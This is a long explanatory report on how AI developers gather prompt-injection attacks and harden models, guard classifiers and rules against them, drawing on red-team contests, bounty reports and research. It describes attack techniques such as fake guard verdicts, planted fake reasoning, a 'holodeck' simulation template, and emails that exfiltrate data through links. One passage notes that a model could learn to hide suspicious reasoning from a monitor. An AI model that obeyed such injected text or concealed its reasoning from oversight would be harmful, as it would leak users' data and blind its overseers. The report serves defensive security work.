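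An attacker can also try to convince the guard itself that a page is safe, a trick Cloudflare also found in malicious programs. So the researchers trained the guards on another 10,500 such attacks and as many harmless pages. In the test, they planted a fake verdict in the format of the guard's own answers. When the fake verdict appeared in both the page text and the screenshot, the larger guard caught 17% of the attacks on one test set without the extra training and all of them with it.

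In the last stage, Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes the attacks. It gets up to five tries per page and receives the results of its earlier tries, including the guard's reasoning. A second instance of Gemini rejects texts that are too weak or too harmless to redirect an agent. The guard then trains on the attacks that got past it. It earns one point for a correct verdict that also locates the injection, half a point for a correct verdict alone, and nothing for a wrong verdict. The attacker then targets the updated guard, for three rounds in total. Unlike GPT-Red, the attacker doesn't retrain and improves only by using its record of earlier tries.

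The researchers tested the guards on websites kept out of training and allowed the attacker ten tries per case. Over the last stage, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.75% to 5.62% against the smaller guard and from 21.88% to 3.12% against the larger one. These percentages all fit a test of 160 cases, which would mean that the attacker beat the improved guards only nine and five times, so the difference between the two guards may be chance. The smaller guard raised false alarms at only 0.26% of 7,605 steps of ordinary browsing by an agent, or about 20 steps.

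The attacker in this test was the same model that had generated the training attacks, so the guards may have learned patterns specific to that model. The researchers also ran a different attack program, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 1,700 text tasks such as answering questions and summarizing reports. It succeeded in about 3% of cases against either guard, compared with about 92% against two of the three existing defenses they tried. This is better evidence that the guards can handle unfamiliar attackers, though the second attacker was also a language model that rewrites its own drafts.

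One failure shows the limits of learning from such attacks. A user asked for a list of ten used bicycles in Berlin for under 200 euros. The attacker added a "Smart Search" box to the page with ten invented listings in exactly the format the user wanted. The guard accepted the page because the box contained no suspicious command and looked like a normal marketplace feature. Cao and colleagues warn that a stricter guard would probably also block many honest websites that offer such summaries.

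### Google's catalog of attacks

Google gets examples of attacks from outside as well as from its own staff. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources for the defense of Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs: human red teams, automated red teams, rewards for outside researchers, and publicly disclosed attacks. The list doesn't include user reports. Google also invites researchers to live events where they can attack features before release.

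Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already have it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to the team responsible for it. All the attacks go into one catalog, and a program called Simula then generates synthetic variants of them. For example, such a program might turn one injection in a calendar invitation into versions in other languages, with other goals, or in emails and shared documents. Gavish writes that the new process has "boosted" the generation of synthetic data by 75%, but doesn't say whether this refers to speed or to volume.

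Google splits the variants into a training set and a validation set to test defenses on examples they haven't seen. If it assigns variants at random, versions of the calendar attack will end up in both sets, and a classifier that has learned to recognize that one attack will score well. A harder test would keep every variant of some attacks out of training. Gavish doesn't explain which method Google uses. When Wallace and colleagues tested a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, they held out entire datasets and all programming tasks.

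### Rewards and contests

The terms of a reward program influence which attacks a company hears about. OpenAI pays outside researchers for new injection techniques if they show a realistic way to expose users' data. An email that makes an agent resign on its user's behalf wouldn't clearly earn a reward, because it exposes no data.

Contests attract many more attempts. In late 2025, 464 people competed for $40,000 in a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan organized with several AI developers and with British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each scenario, contestants could plant text in one place, such as an email or a code comment, to make an AI agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide what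 had happened. A program usually checked the action, and a language model graded the answer, so these attacks were labeled too.

After the organizers removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts against 13 models remained, of which 8,648 (3.2%) had succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had an easier task than most criminals would, because they could read the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action to trigger. But successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so the contestants hadn't run out of attacks when it ended.

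The 8,648 successes contain far fewer distinct ideas. One contestant's template told the model that it was inside a simulation, such as a "holodeck", and gave it a fake control panel. Among the successful attacks the researchers selected for further study, 63 were nearly identical versions of this template, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who trained on all 63 would learn mostly about one trick. Prizes can also skew the data. A contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, but a criminal has little reason to keep an injection short.

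Developers don't have equal access to these attacks. Gray Swan gave the participating companies the data on their own models and on models with public weights. It gave the two government institutes the full set and published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial ones. The published attacks are probably the least useful for a company that only builds applications, since they fail against the strongest models. Microsoft publicly released the data from its own contest (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). In an earlier, larger contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

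### What outsiders still find

To compare its attacker with people, OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a copy of the contest's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the contestants. The gap probably overstates GPT-Red's advantage, because GPT-5.1 entered only in the contest's second main wave and received fewer attempts than the other models, while GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

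Some evidence suggests that in-house attacks resemble outside ones. The contestants' most successful strategy was also to plant fake reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of the 13,878 attempts that used it. Wallace and colleagues say that their attacker found the method independently. OpenAI also ran the contestants' successful attacks against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks but not on these. None of them worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. However, the contestants had written these attacks for older models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6. Most injections that researchers have found on the public web are simpler still, so a model that resists GPT-Red may already resist most of them. Skilled outsiders who can experiment on the current model are the greater concern.

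Outside researchers have found attacks that developers' own testing had not prevented. Fortune (2025) reported that several security researchers manipulated OpenAI's Atlas agent after its launch in October 2025, using a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. OpenAI says it had been working on defenses since long before the launch, but it hasn't said whether its trained attacker was already in use by then. OpenAI has also published an injection that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email told ChatGPT to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system", and it worked half the time in testing. Guan also found flaws in three companies' coding agents.

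OpenAI replies that, unlike outsiders, it can see the agent's private reasoning, knows how its defenses work, and has enormous computing power. A developer can also start attacking a model before release, while most outsiders have to wait. But outsiders can train attackers too. The method in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* uses only the target's responses, which any customer can get. GPT-Red doesn't need the defender's weights, although it often receives the full trace and the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. The developer also has to anticipate every attack that could work, since an outsider needs to find only one.

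Defenders may therefore trust good results on in-house tests too much. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension with a program that tries and combines techniques Anthropic already knew to be effective. Such a program can find new combinations but is unlikely to find a new technique. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The two tests cover different situations, so the gap doesn't measure what Anthropic missed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but more often when attacks arrived through tools and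 outside content, which is how third parties can attack users.

A developer could estimate how much its own search misses by using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose in-house testers have found 200 distinct attack techniques and outsiders then report 50, of which 40 are already on the list. The in-house search has found 80% of what the outsiders found. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total number of techniques is

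*N* = 200 × 50 / 40 = 250

so about 50 techniques would be missing from the in-house list, and ten of those would now be known from the reports. Google checks each new attack for duplicates, so it could probably make this calculation, but Gavish gives no such figures. The true number missing would probably be higher, because testers and outsiders both tend to find the easy attacks first.

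## How the main model is retrained against injection

Once a developer has collected successful attacks, it can train the main model to resist them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5, covering one hardening cycle from the choice of attacks to the release.

### Choosing the attacks

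The researchers invented conversations in which the user has revealed something private. In one scenario, the user asks Gemini to summarize her latest email after a passport number has been mentioned. The email is from the attacker and contains an instruction to send the number to the attacker's address. The attacker doesn't know the number or what else the user has said, so the same text has to work in many conversations. For each scenario the researchers created 2,000 conversations, used some of them to search for effective attack texts, and measured the attack success rate on 500 others.

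Three programs searched for injections that worked. In Actor-Critic, one language model proposes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to carry out the attack. Beam Search starts with a plain request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make success more likely. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses only Gemini's responses. Since a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a failed attack came, TAP ranks failures by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn Gemini's output into the command the attacker wants.

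Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no injection defenses, at least one attack program succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario, and TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly all scenarios. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to create.

Each program produces only a handful of successful texts, too few for training. The researchers therefore gave these texts to a fourth program, Linear Generation, which uses a language model to rewrite them for new scenarios and writing styles. This produced many thousands of successful attacks.

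### Pairing each attack with the right behavior

Each training example also needs a correct response. To get one, the researchers added a warning after the email, telling Gemini not to expose private information, and ran the same conversation again. They kept the responses in which the attack failed. A second model compared each response with the user's request, without seeing the email, and the researchers discarded any response that still followed the attacker. The remaining responses did what the user had asked, such as summarizing the email.

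Gemini wrote these responses itself, so they were close to its usual output and training on them was less likely to change its other behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give the good response to the attack without the warning. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a written response because it only scores what the model does.

If the model is penalized whenever a monitor reading its reasoning during live use sees it following an injection, it might learn to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. The monitor would then stop working. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google as saying it avoids "using monitor outputs as a training signal" for this reason. A spam filter's owner doesn't face this problem when training on the filter's past decisions, though the retrained filter may still repeat earlier mistakes.

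### How much the training helped

The researchers then attacked Gemini 2.5 again, using the three programs to search for new texts that worked against the hardened model. This is an adaptive attack, because the search responds to the defense. The table gives the success rate of the best text each program found in the passport scenario. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results test whether the training also protects functions it didn't cover.

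| Where the attacker plants the text | Attack program | Gemini 2.0, undefended | Gemini 2.5, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarize this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning percentage points, since the average of the six rates fell from about 89% to 42%. The model learned to resist random tokens almost completely, even in calendar events, but was much less resistant to attacks in ordinary language. TAP also found its best text with fewer queries than before, needing 2,160 to Gemini 2.5 in each scenario, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 to Gemini 2.0.

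Before the adaptive attacks, the researchers tested both models on 1,799 prompts containing attack texts they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks used five functions that weren't in the training set. They succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

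The comparison is imperfect because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in much more than its injection training. The researchers think its greater ability probably made attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that general improvements didn't bring similar gains in resistance to attack. So a developer can't assume that its next model will be safer without new training against injection.

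The tests also cover only text attacks that trigger a single extra action, and the same attack programs produced both the training and the test attacks. Shi and colleagues say the protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack is "unquantifiable". The Gray Swan contest later gave some indication of that protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models.

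Google intended the training to be combined with other defenses. Adding the warning to the hardened model reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without the training, so most of the protection in this scenario came from one added instruction. But a general assistant can't always use that warning, because users sometimes want it to share their private details, for instance with an airline.

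### Testing for lost abilities

The hardened model might ignore instructions it should follow. For example, if a user asks an assistant to open an email from her accountant and carry out the requests in it, a model that has learned too strongly to ignore instructions in emails might only summarize the message. Some earlier research found that training on attacks makes models slightly worse at ordinary tasks, but Shi and colleagues argue that developers can avoid a noticeable loss if they make the effort.

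Google reports that the hardened Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models at the time with a score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between their answers. The score is weak evidence about how much hardening degraded the model, because Google doesn't compare it with the score of an unhardened version. People voting on chat answers would also be unlikely to notice that the model had become worse at following an accountant's email.

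A provider can check a new spam filter by measuring its two kinds of error on a sample of labeled mail. A general-purpose model needs broader testing because training could damage its ability to write code, translate or operate other software. Resistance to injection also varies with the task, so a developer that tests only one environment can miss a weakness in another. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

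Most of the testing before a major release has little to do with injection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is 217 pages long according to thezvi, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and alignment. Developers need these tests mainly because each new model is more capable than the last. An update that only added injection training to an existing model could probably be released after fewer tests.

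Google added the injection examples to Gemini 2.5's general training data and chose the final version by its normal process, so the fix had to wait until the rest of the model was ready. Shi and colleagues don't report how long each step took. But programs found the attacks and wrote the training examples, and one search needed only thousands of queries, so most of the time probably went to training, testing and waiting for the release.

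A staged release can add another delay. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, it gave access first to a small group of cyber defenders. It plans to add other trusted partners and later open the model to ordinary developers and consumers, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Caution makes sense mainly because Carbon is unusually good at finding flaws in software, but it also means that people whose assistants read their email must wait for the model's better injection resistance.

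### How slow the cycle is

Retraining a large model is slower than editing a list of blocked senders, but large developers now release new models often. Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026. The company released Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days later, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days after that. Google's interval was shorter. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying on 28 October that Gemini 4 Argon had come out "just two weeks ago".

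These intervals don't tell us how long it takes to get from a new attack to a hardened model. A company can work on several models at once, so Google may have started training Carbon long before it released Argon. The training set also has to close some time before release. Suppose a developer releases a model every *T* days and stops adding attacks *C* days before each release. If it finds attacks at random times, an attack waits on average

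*C* + *T*/2

days for the release that covers it. With *T* = 60 and an invented *C* of 30, the average is 60 days. An attack found the day before the set closes waits 31 days, and one found the day after waits 89. That is similar to the 60-day buffer Stripe has used for its fraud models, although Stripe needs the buffer for labels to arrive, while a developer that finds its own attacks has the labels immediately.

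Developers can retrain a narrower model faster. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections against the Atlas agent, the company trained updated models against the attacker, focusing on the attacks that worked at the time. It had already sent the new version to all Atlas users when it announced the change on 22 December 2025. OpenAI calls the process a "rapid response loop" but doesn't say how many days passed between the discovery and the release.

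Atlas had launched in October, so the cycle took about two months at most if the attacker found these injections after the launch, though OpenAI may have found them earlier. Release was also easier than in most cases because OpenAI owned both the model and the browser and could replace the model by updating the browser. OpenAI says it can use the same process when it sees outsiders attacking its users, by imitating their methods and training against the results.

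### Whether each release resists injection better

Frequent releases help only if the new versions are more resistant, and the published figures on this are mixed. The clearest comparison is a benchmark Anthropic built with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results. An attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%. So after 57 days, Anthropic had a model that attackers beat less than half as often on this test.

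OpenAI's models improved much less. In the same results, 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is surprising because GPT-5.6 resisted the Gray Swan contestants' attacks well in OpenAI's own test. Anthropic may have tested the model without safeguards that OpenAI adds in its own products, or with different attacks. Both companies also had an interest in how their tests came out. A newer model doesn't necessarily have a better defense.

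Google has reported figures for its newest models on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. According to Help Net Security, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Argon and never against Carbon. Help Net Security doesn't report how many attempts the attacker had. Argon's 0.7% would be worse than Opus 5's result if the attacker had one attempt and better if the attacker had 15.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a strong attack beat Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. That 4.7% can't be compared directly with the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 because the two figures come from different tests. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the earlier test because Claude models had almost reached its limit.

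The new benchmark contains 1,130 attacks chosen because they work in many situations. If the attackers can't revise them for each new model, the benchmark resembles the easier of Google's two tests of Gemini 2.5. Old attacks succeeded 18% of the time in that test, while new ones succeeded 94.6% of the time in the other. The 2026 models may be far stronger than Gemini 2.5, but low success rates for a fixed list of attacks can't show whether they are.

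Results for browser agents also mix the effects of training with those of other defenses. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time, down from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different Claude line. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is therefore a small improvement over Opus 4.8 with safeguards. Anthropic can also change some of those safeguards without waiting for a new model.

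### From a reported flaw to a fix

Outside researchers' dated accounts of reporting injection flaws give a rough idea of how long a response takes in practice. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email an employee instructions that made Copilot leak internal information, without the employee clicking on anything.

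Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May (Positive Technologies, *PT-2025-25212*), about four months after it was reported. The flaw was added to the CVE list on 11 June (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, the problem took five months to resolve fully, and Aim Security waited until then to publish. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

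The fix probably changed the software around the model. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a version of a known attack in which the assistant sends private data to the attacker's server by putting it in the address of a link. The attack also had to get around the restrictions on which outside addresses a page may contact. Programmers can block both steps in ordinary code. The phrase "on its servers" doesn't prove that the fix was ordinary code, since Microsoft would also install a retrained model there. But if it was, the four months did not involve model training.

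Anthropic also made a change outside the model, blocking one command, after Aonan Guan reported a flaw in its Claude Code Security Review in October 2025. *The Trifecta*, a report by the security company Tenable, describes three further flaws in Google's Gemini products. Two let attackers plant injections in search data and system logs, and the third let them leak users' saved information and location through Gemini's browsing tool. Tenable says Google has fixed all three. These flaws, too, depended on what Gemini's tools could read and where they could send data.

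OpenAI, by contrast, published the Atlas resignation email example only after the update had reached all users. Companies that find an attack themselves can choose this order, and outsiders then can't calculate how long users were exposed. Most published timelines therefore come from flaws that outsiders found.

### Customers who stay on an old version

Many businesses don't use the newest model. A company that builds an email assistant on another developer's model can often stay on a particular dated version, which programmers call pinning. Pinning makes sense because the company has tested its instructions on that version, and a new one might format replies differently or handle a customer's complaint in a way nobody has checked.

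OpenAI writes that its training "burns in" resistance to injection in the model it produces. A pinned version gets no benefit from later training because its weights don't change, so an injection that worked when the company chose that version will still work. On Anthropic's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. A customer who stayed on Opus 4.8 after July 2026 kept the more vulnerable model.

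Email providers replace a spam filter for all users at once. Microsoft could likewise fix the EchoLeak vulnerability for every customer without anyone installing anything, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers. Retraining a model doesn't help customers who have pinned an older version until they test and accept the new one, though the developer can still protect them with safeguards that it runs around every version. If testing and acceptance take three months, the people whose email the assistant reads wait three months longer for the protection from retraining.

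Publishing an attack can make things worse for companies still running an older model. OpenAI could safely describe the resignation email because all Atlas users already had the new model. If thousands of companies were still running the old one in their own products, the same description would show attackers what to try. The developer can eventually retire the old version, usually after giving customers notice, but it can't retire a model whose weights it has published, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

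## Rules and guard classifiers that can be updated within hours

Developers can protect customers who stay on an old model by changing the safeguards around it, and some of those changes need no training. Suppose someone discovers an email that makes an assistant copy the user's tax documents into a link's address, so the attacker's server receives them when the link loads. The company running the assistant could block the attacker's domain, reword the assistant's instructions, retrain a guard classifier, or wait for a hardened model.

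### Which layers change fastest

Gavish describes how Google updates each of these layers for Gemini in its Workspace products. The layer Google can change fastest is what it calls deterministic defenses, which are ordinary code that follows fixed rules. These defenses include asking the user for confirmation, removing suspicious links, and limiting which tools the assistant may use one after another. Google's staff control them through settings in a central "Policy Engine" and can respond to an immediate threat with "point fixes", such as a regular expression (a search pattern for text) that matches a known attack. Gavish says this layer acts faster than a model refresh, but gives no times.

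Some point fixes last longer than others. If Google blocked the domain that receives the tax documents, the attacker could register another within minutes. A rule requiring confirmation whenever the assistant opens an outside link after reading a stranger's email would still work if the attacker changed the domain and the wording. It would also interrupt many people who had a good reason to open the link.

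Google also uses language models to detect injections. It improves them by rewording their instructions and measuring the effect on synthetic variants of the attacks in its catalog. This needs no training, and a company that builds on another developer's model can do it too. The benefit of added instructions varies a lot. One added warning stopped most attacks in one of Google's tests of Gemini 2.5. The gain was smaller for Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent's susceptibility in 31 injection scenarios was 62% without defenses, 47% with added instructions alone, and 23% for the final model, which OpenAI had also made more robust.

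Guard classifiers take longer to update than rules because they need new training examples, a training run and more testing. Model hardening is slowest because the fix usually waits for the next release. Google tests changes to any of these layers by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defense, to see how much protection it adds.

### Cisco's route from a report to a rule

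Cisco sells guardrails that screen the inputs and outputs of other companies' language models. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how the company updates them. They argue that no known defense can stop every new attack, so defenders should concentrate on responding quickly, as makers of antivirus software do.

Every night a program collects the past day's research papers, security blog posts and entries in vulnerability databases. Analysts can add other reports by hand. The system then gives each report a score from 0 to 5:

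*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the models it affects, *S* the credibility of the source, and *E* how easy the attack is to carry out and to build a defense for. A research paper describing an injection with *T* = 5, *M* = 4, *E* = 5 and *S* = 2 would score about 3.8. If a trusted security team reported the same attack with *S* = 5, the score would be about 4.8. Cisco gives research papers less credibility because nobody has reviewed them and some are theoretical. Reports above a threshold go to an analyst, and the system archives the rest.

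*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a jailbreak defense that searches for new papers in a similar way and adds them to its knowledge base. Papers can't reveal attacks that criminals have kept private. To find those, Cisco has telemetry from its customers' guardrails, which includes the prompts only when the customer allows it.

A language model drafts a report on each attack that reaches an analyst, and the analyst corrects it. If the attack has recognizable wording, the analyst writes a rule in YARA, a tool that security researchers originally used to identify malware. A rule can require several text patterns in the same message. For the tax email, these might be the words "tax documents", a web address and an instruction to add text to that address. A rule that looked for only one of these would block a lot of ordinary mail.

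Cisco then runs the new set of signatures on every prompt in its database, and staff review any prompts that the old and new sets treat differently. Next it tests the complete guardrail on a large collection of prompts. This is fairly quick because the classifiers haven't changed, so Cisco can reuse their stored scores. Finally, it releases the signatures to customers in stages. Swanda and colleagues say the goal is a "swift release", but don't report how long a release takes.

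Meanwhile, analysts add the new technique to a program that generates training examples for the classifier by applying attack techniques to a list of harmful requests. Releasing a retrained classifier takes "several days to weeks". Experts compare its verdicts with those of the current version and write signatures to correct any systematic mistakes, including false positives. Then Cisco runs it in shadow deployment, where it processes live traffic and records its verdicts but can't block anything. If the results are good, Cisco gradually moves customers to the new version.

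Cisco is more careful with classifiers than with signatures because it can predict what a signature will do. A new signature affects only the messages it matches, while retraining a classifier can change the score of every message, including some that a customer's business depends on. Cisco therefore installs each new classifier version beside the one in use, which it leaves unchanged, so that customers can switch back immediately. Swanda and colleagues note that security companies have broken their customers' systems with bad updates before, and cite the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world.

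### Learning from one example

Analysts need only a few examples to write a signature, while a classifier normally needs many. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could also learn from very few. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing a handful of examples, instead of looking for a defense that resists every jailbreak. They pointed out that some of the strongest fixed defenses had failed within hours of their release.

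The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a harmful request in code or leading up to it over several messages. They gave the defender as little as one successful example of each. A language model then summarized how the example worked and wrote similar prompts that asked for other harmful things. These variants, 1,000 per strategy, became training data for five defenses. The researchers tested each defense on new attacks that used the same strategies and on modified attacks that neither the example nor the training data had covered.

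| Defense | What it does with the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains a guard classifier on them | Best on both tests |
| Regular expressions | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on modified attacks |
| Embedding classifier | Converts prompts to lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on those | Much weaker on modified attacks |
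| Few-shot guard | Shows the guard the five most similar examples with each new prompt | Lost less on modified attacks than regular expressions did |
| Defense prompt | Adds text to the user's prompt to neutralize the attack | Sometimes did better on modified attacks |

Given one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks using those strategies and more than 15-fold on modified attacks. Regular expressions cut it more than 15-fold on attacks using the same strategies.

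Regular expressions probably did worse on the modified attacks because they match characters. In one strategy, the original attacks encoded the request with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, or with numeric codes for the letters. The modified attacks used Morse code instead. A pattern that recognizes shifted letters won't match dots and dashes, but a trained classifier may have learned something more general about encoded requests.

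Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests when the guard was trained on copies of the single example, and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained on 1,000 synthetic variants per strategy. Regular expressions improved less, with attack success falling by about half. All five defenses refused more harmless requests than before, though the increase for the fine-tuned guard was very small.

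"Rapid" here means that the defender needed few examples. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how many hours each defense took. They also assumed that the developer could find successful jailbreaks afterwards by examining the model's answers. That is reasonable when the answer contains instructions for a weapon, but the final answer after an indirect injection may look normal. They warn that rapid response suits attacks that each do little damage. It can't help a user whose tax documents have already gone to the attacker.

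### Retraining a guard in a day

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has published update times for its guard classifier, which has 1.7 billion weights and labels conversations as harmful or harmless. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that has updated the classifier since April 2026.

An update starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Some threats are new jailbreak techniques, which staff find through customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Others are harmful subjects that the guard wasn't trained on, such as requests for help with gambling, which a bank might notice in its own traffic. SESG also searches for conversations that differ in meaning from everything in the training set, and reports any group of 30 or more to the staff.

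Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a jailbreak technique that rewrote harmful requests in classical Chinese, SESG worked out rules for the style from the staff's examples and applied them to both harmful and harmless requests from Sangfor's collection. The harmless examples train the guard not to treat classical Chinese itself as dangerous.

To validate a batch, SESG checks the labels and sends faulty examples back for repair. It then runs the current guard on each example eight times and keeps every example the guard got wrong or was unsure about. It keeps only some of the easy ones, so the final set contains 50% to 70% of the original batch.

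SESG then trains a new guard on this set and everything it kept from earlier rounds. It starts from the original base model each time, so Sangfor can discard a bad version without affecting later ones. The new guard passes if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score is F1, which combines the share of harmful cases the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A score below 90 sends the process back to generation, and a result in between leads to a second stage of training. After two failures, the staff take over.

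Most rounds took about 16 hours: two of staff work, five of generation, three of validation and six of training on eight graphics processors. Rounds with the second training stage took about 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat to do the work by hand, and could handle at most three or four threats a month. From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the language models couldn't write that language well enough.

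The new versions also raised fewer false alarms on the new threats. The guard that Sangfor installed in March caught 97.4% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the update for role-play, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

The 16 hours start when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the time needed to notice the attack and find 30 examples. Ming and colleagues write that Sangfor's pace now depends on how fast threats appear and "clear release review", but don't say how long the review takes. They keep the human confirmation because it makes it harder for attackers to poison the training data. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it couldn't yet learn from an attack that develops over a long conversation.

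All six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail are jailbreak techniques or harmful subjects, not indirect injections. Thirty examples of planted instructions that steal data would be harder to find because such injections are rare on the public web, so a developer would probably have to get most of them from red teaming.

A guard can also detect unfamiliar attacks and update itself. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small guard with 137 million weights that measures how far each prompt is from its training data. When a prompt is far enough away, the guard learns from it by adjusting a small part of its weights. It reached its best defense rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta. Yang and colleagues tested it only on jailbreaks.

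The method depends on attacks looking unusual. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, it detected no examples of two kinds of misinformation, which read like ordinary text. It marked only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats as unusual. Many injections would also look ordinary. For example, the fake compliance email that fooled ChatGPT in tests resembles the routine messages that companies send every day.

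### Updates against planted instructions

There is less evidence on indirect injection, but in January 2025 OpenAI reported on a separate monitor that watched the screen of its Operator agent and paused the task if it suspected an injection. After testers found new attacks in one red teaming session, OpenAI raised the share of attacks that the monitor caught from 79% to 99% "in just one day".

The 99% comes from a test on 77 attacks from red teaming sessions, of which the monitor missed one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used any of these attacks to improve the monitor. If it did, the test would show that OpenAI can block known attacks within a day, but not that the monitor would recognize new ones. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it retrained the monitor or only changed its instructions. Still, the example suggests a developer that already has the attacks and runs the safeguard itself can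 quickly change a safeguard against indirect injection.

Central control also helps companies notice attacks and release fixes. Willison, who generally distrusts guardrails, welcomed OpenAI's rapid response plans for its Atlas browser because the company can look for new attack patterns across all its users.

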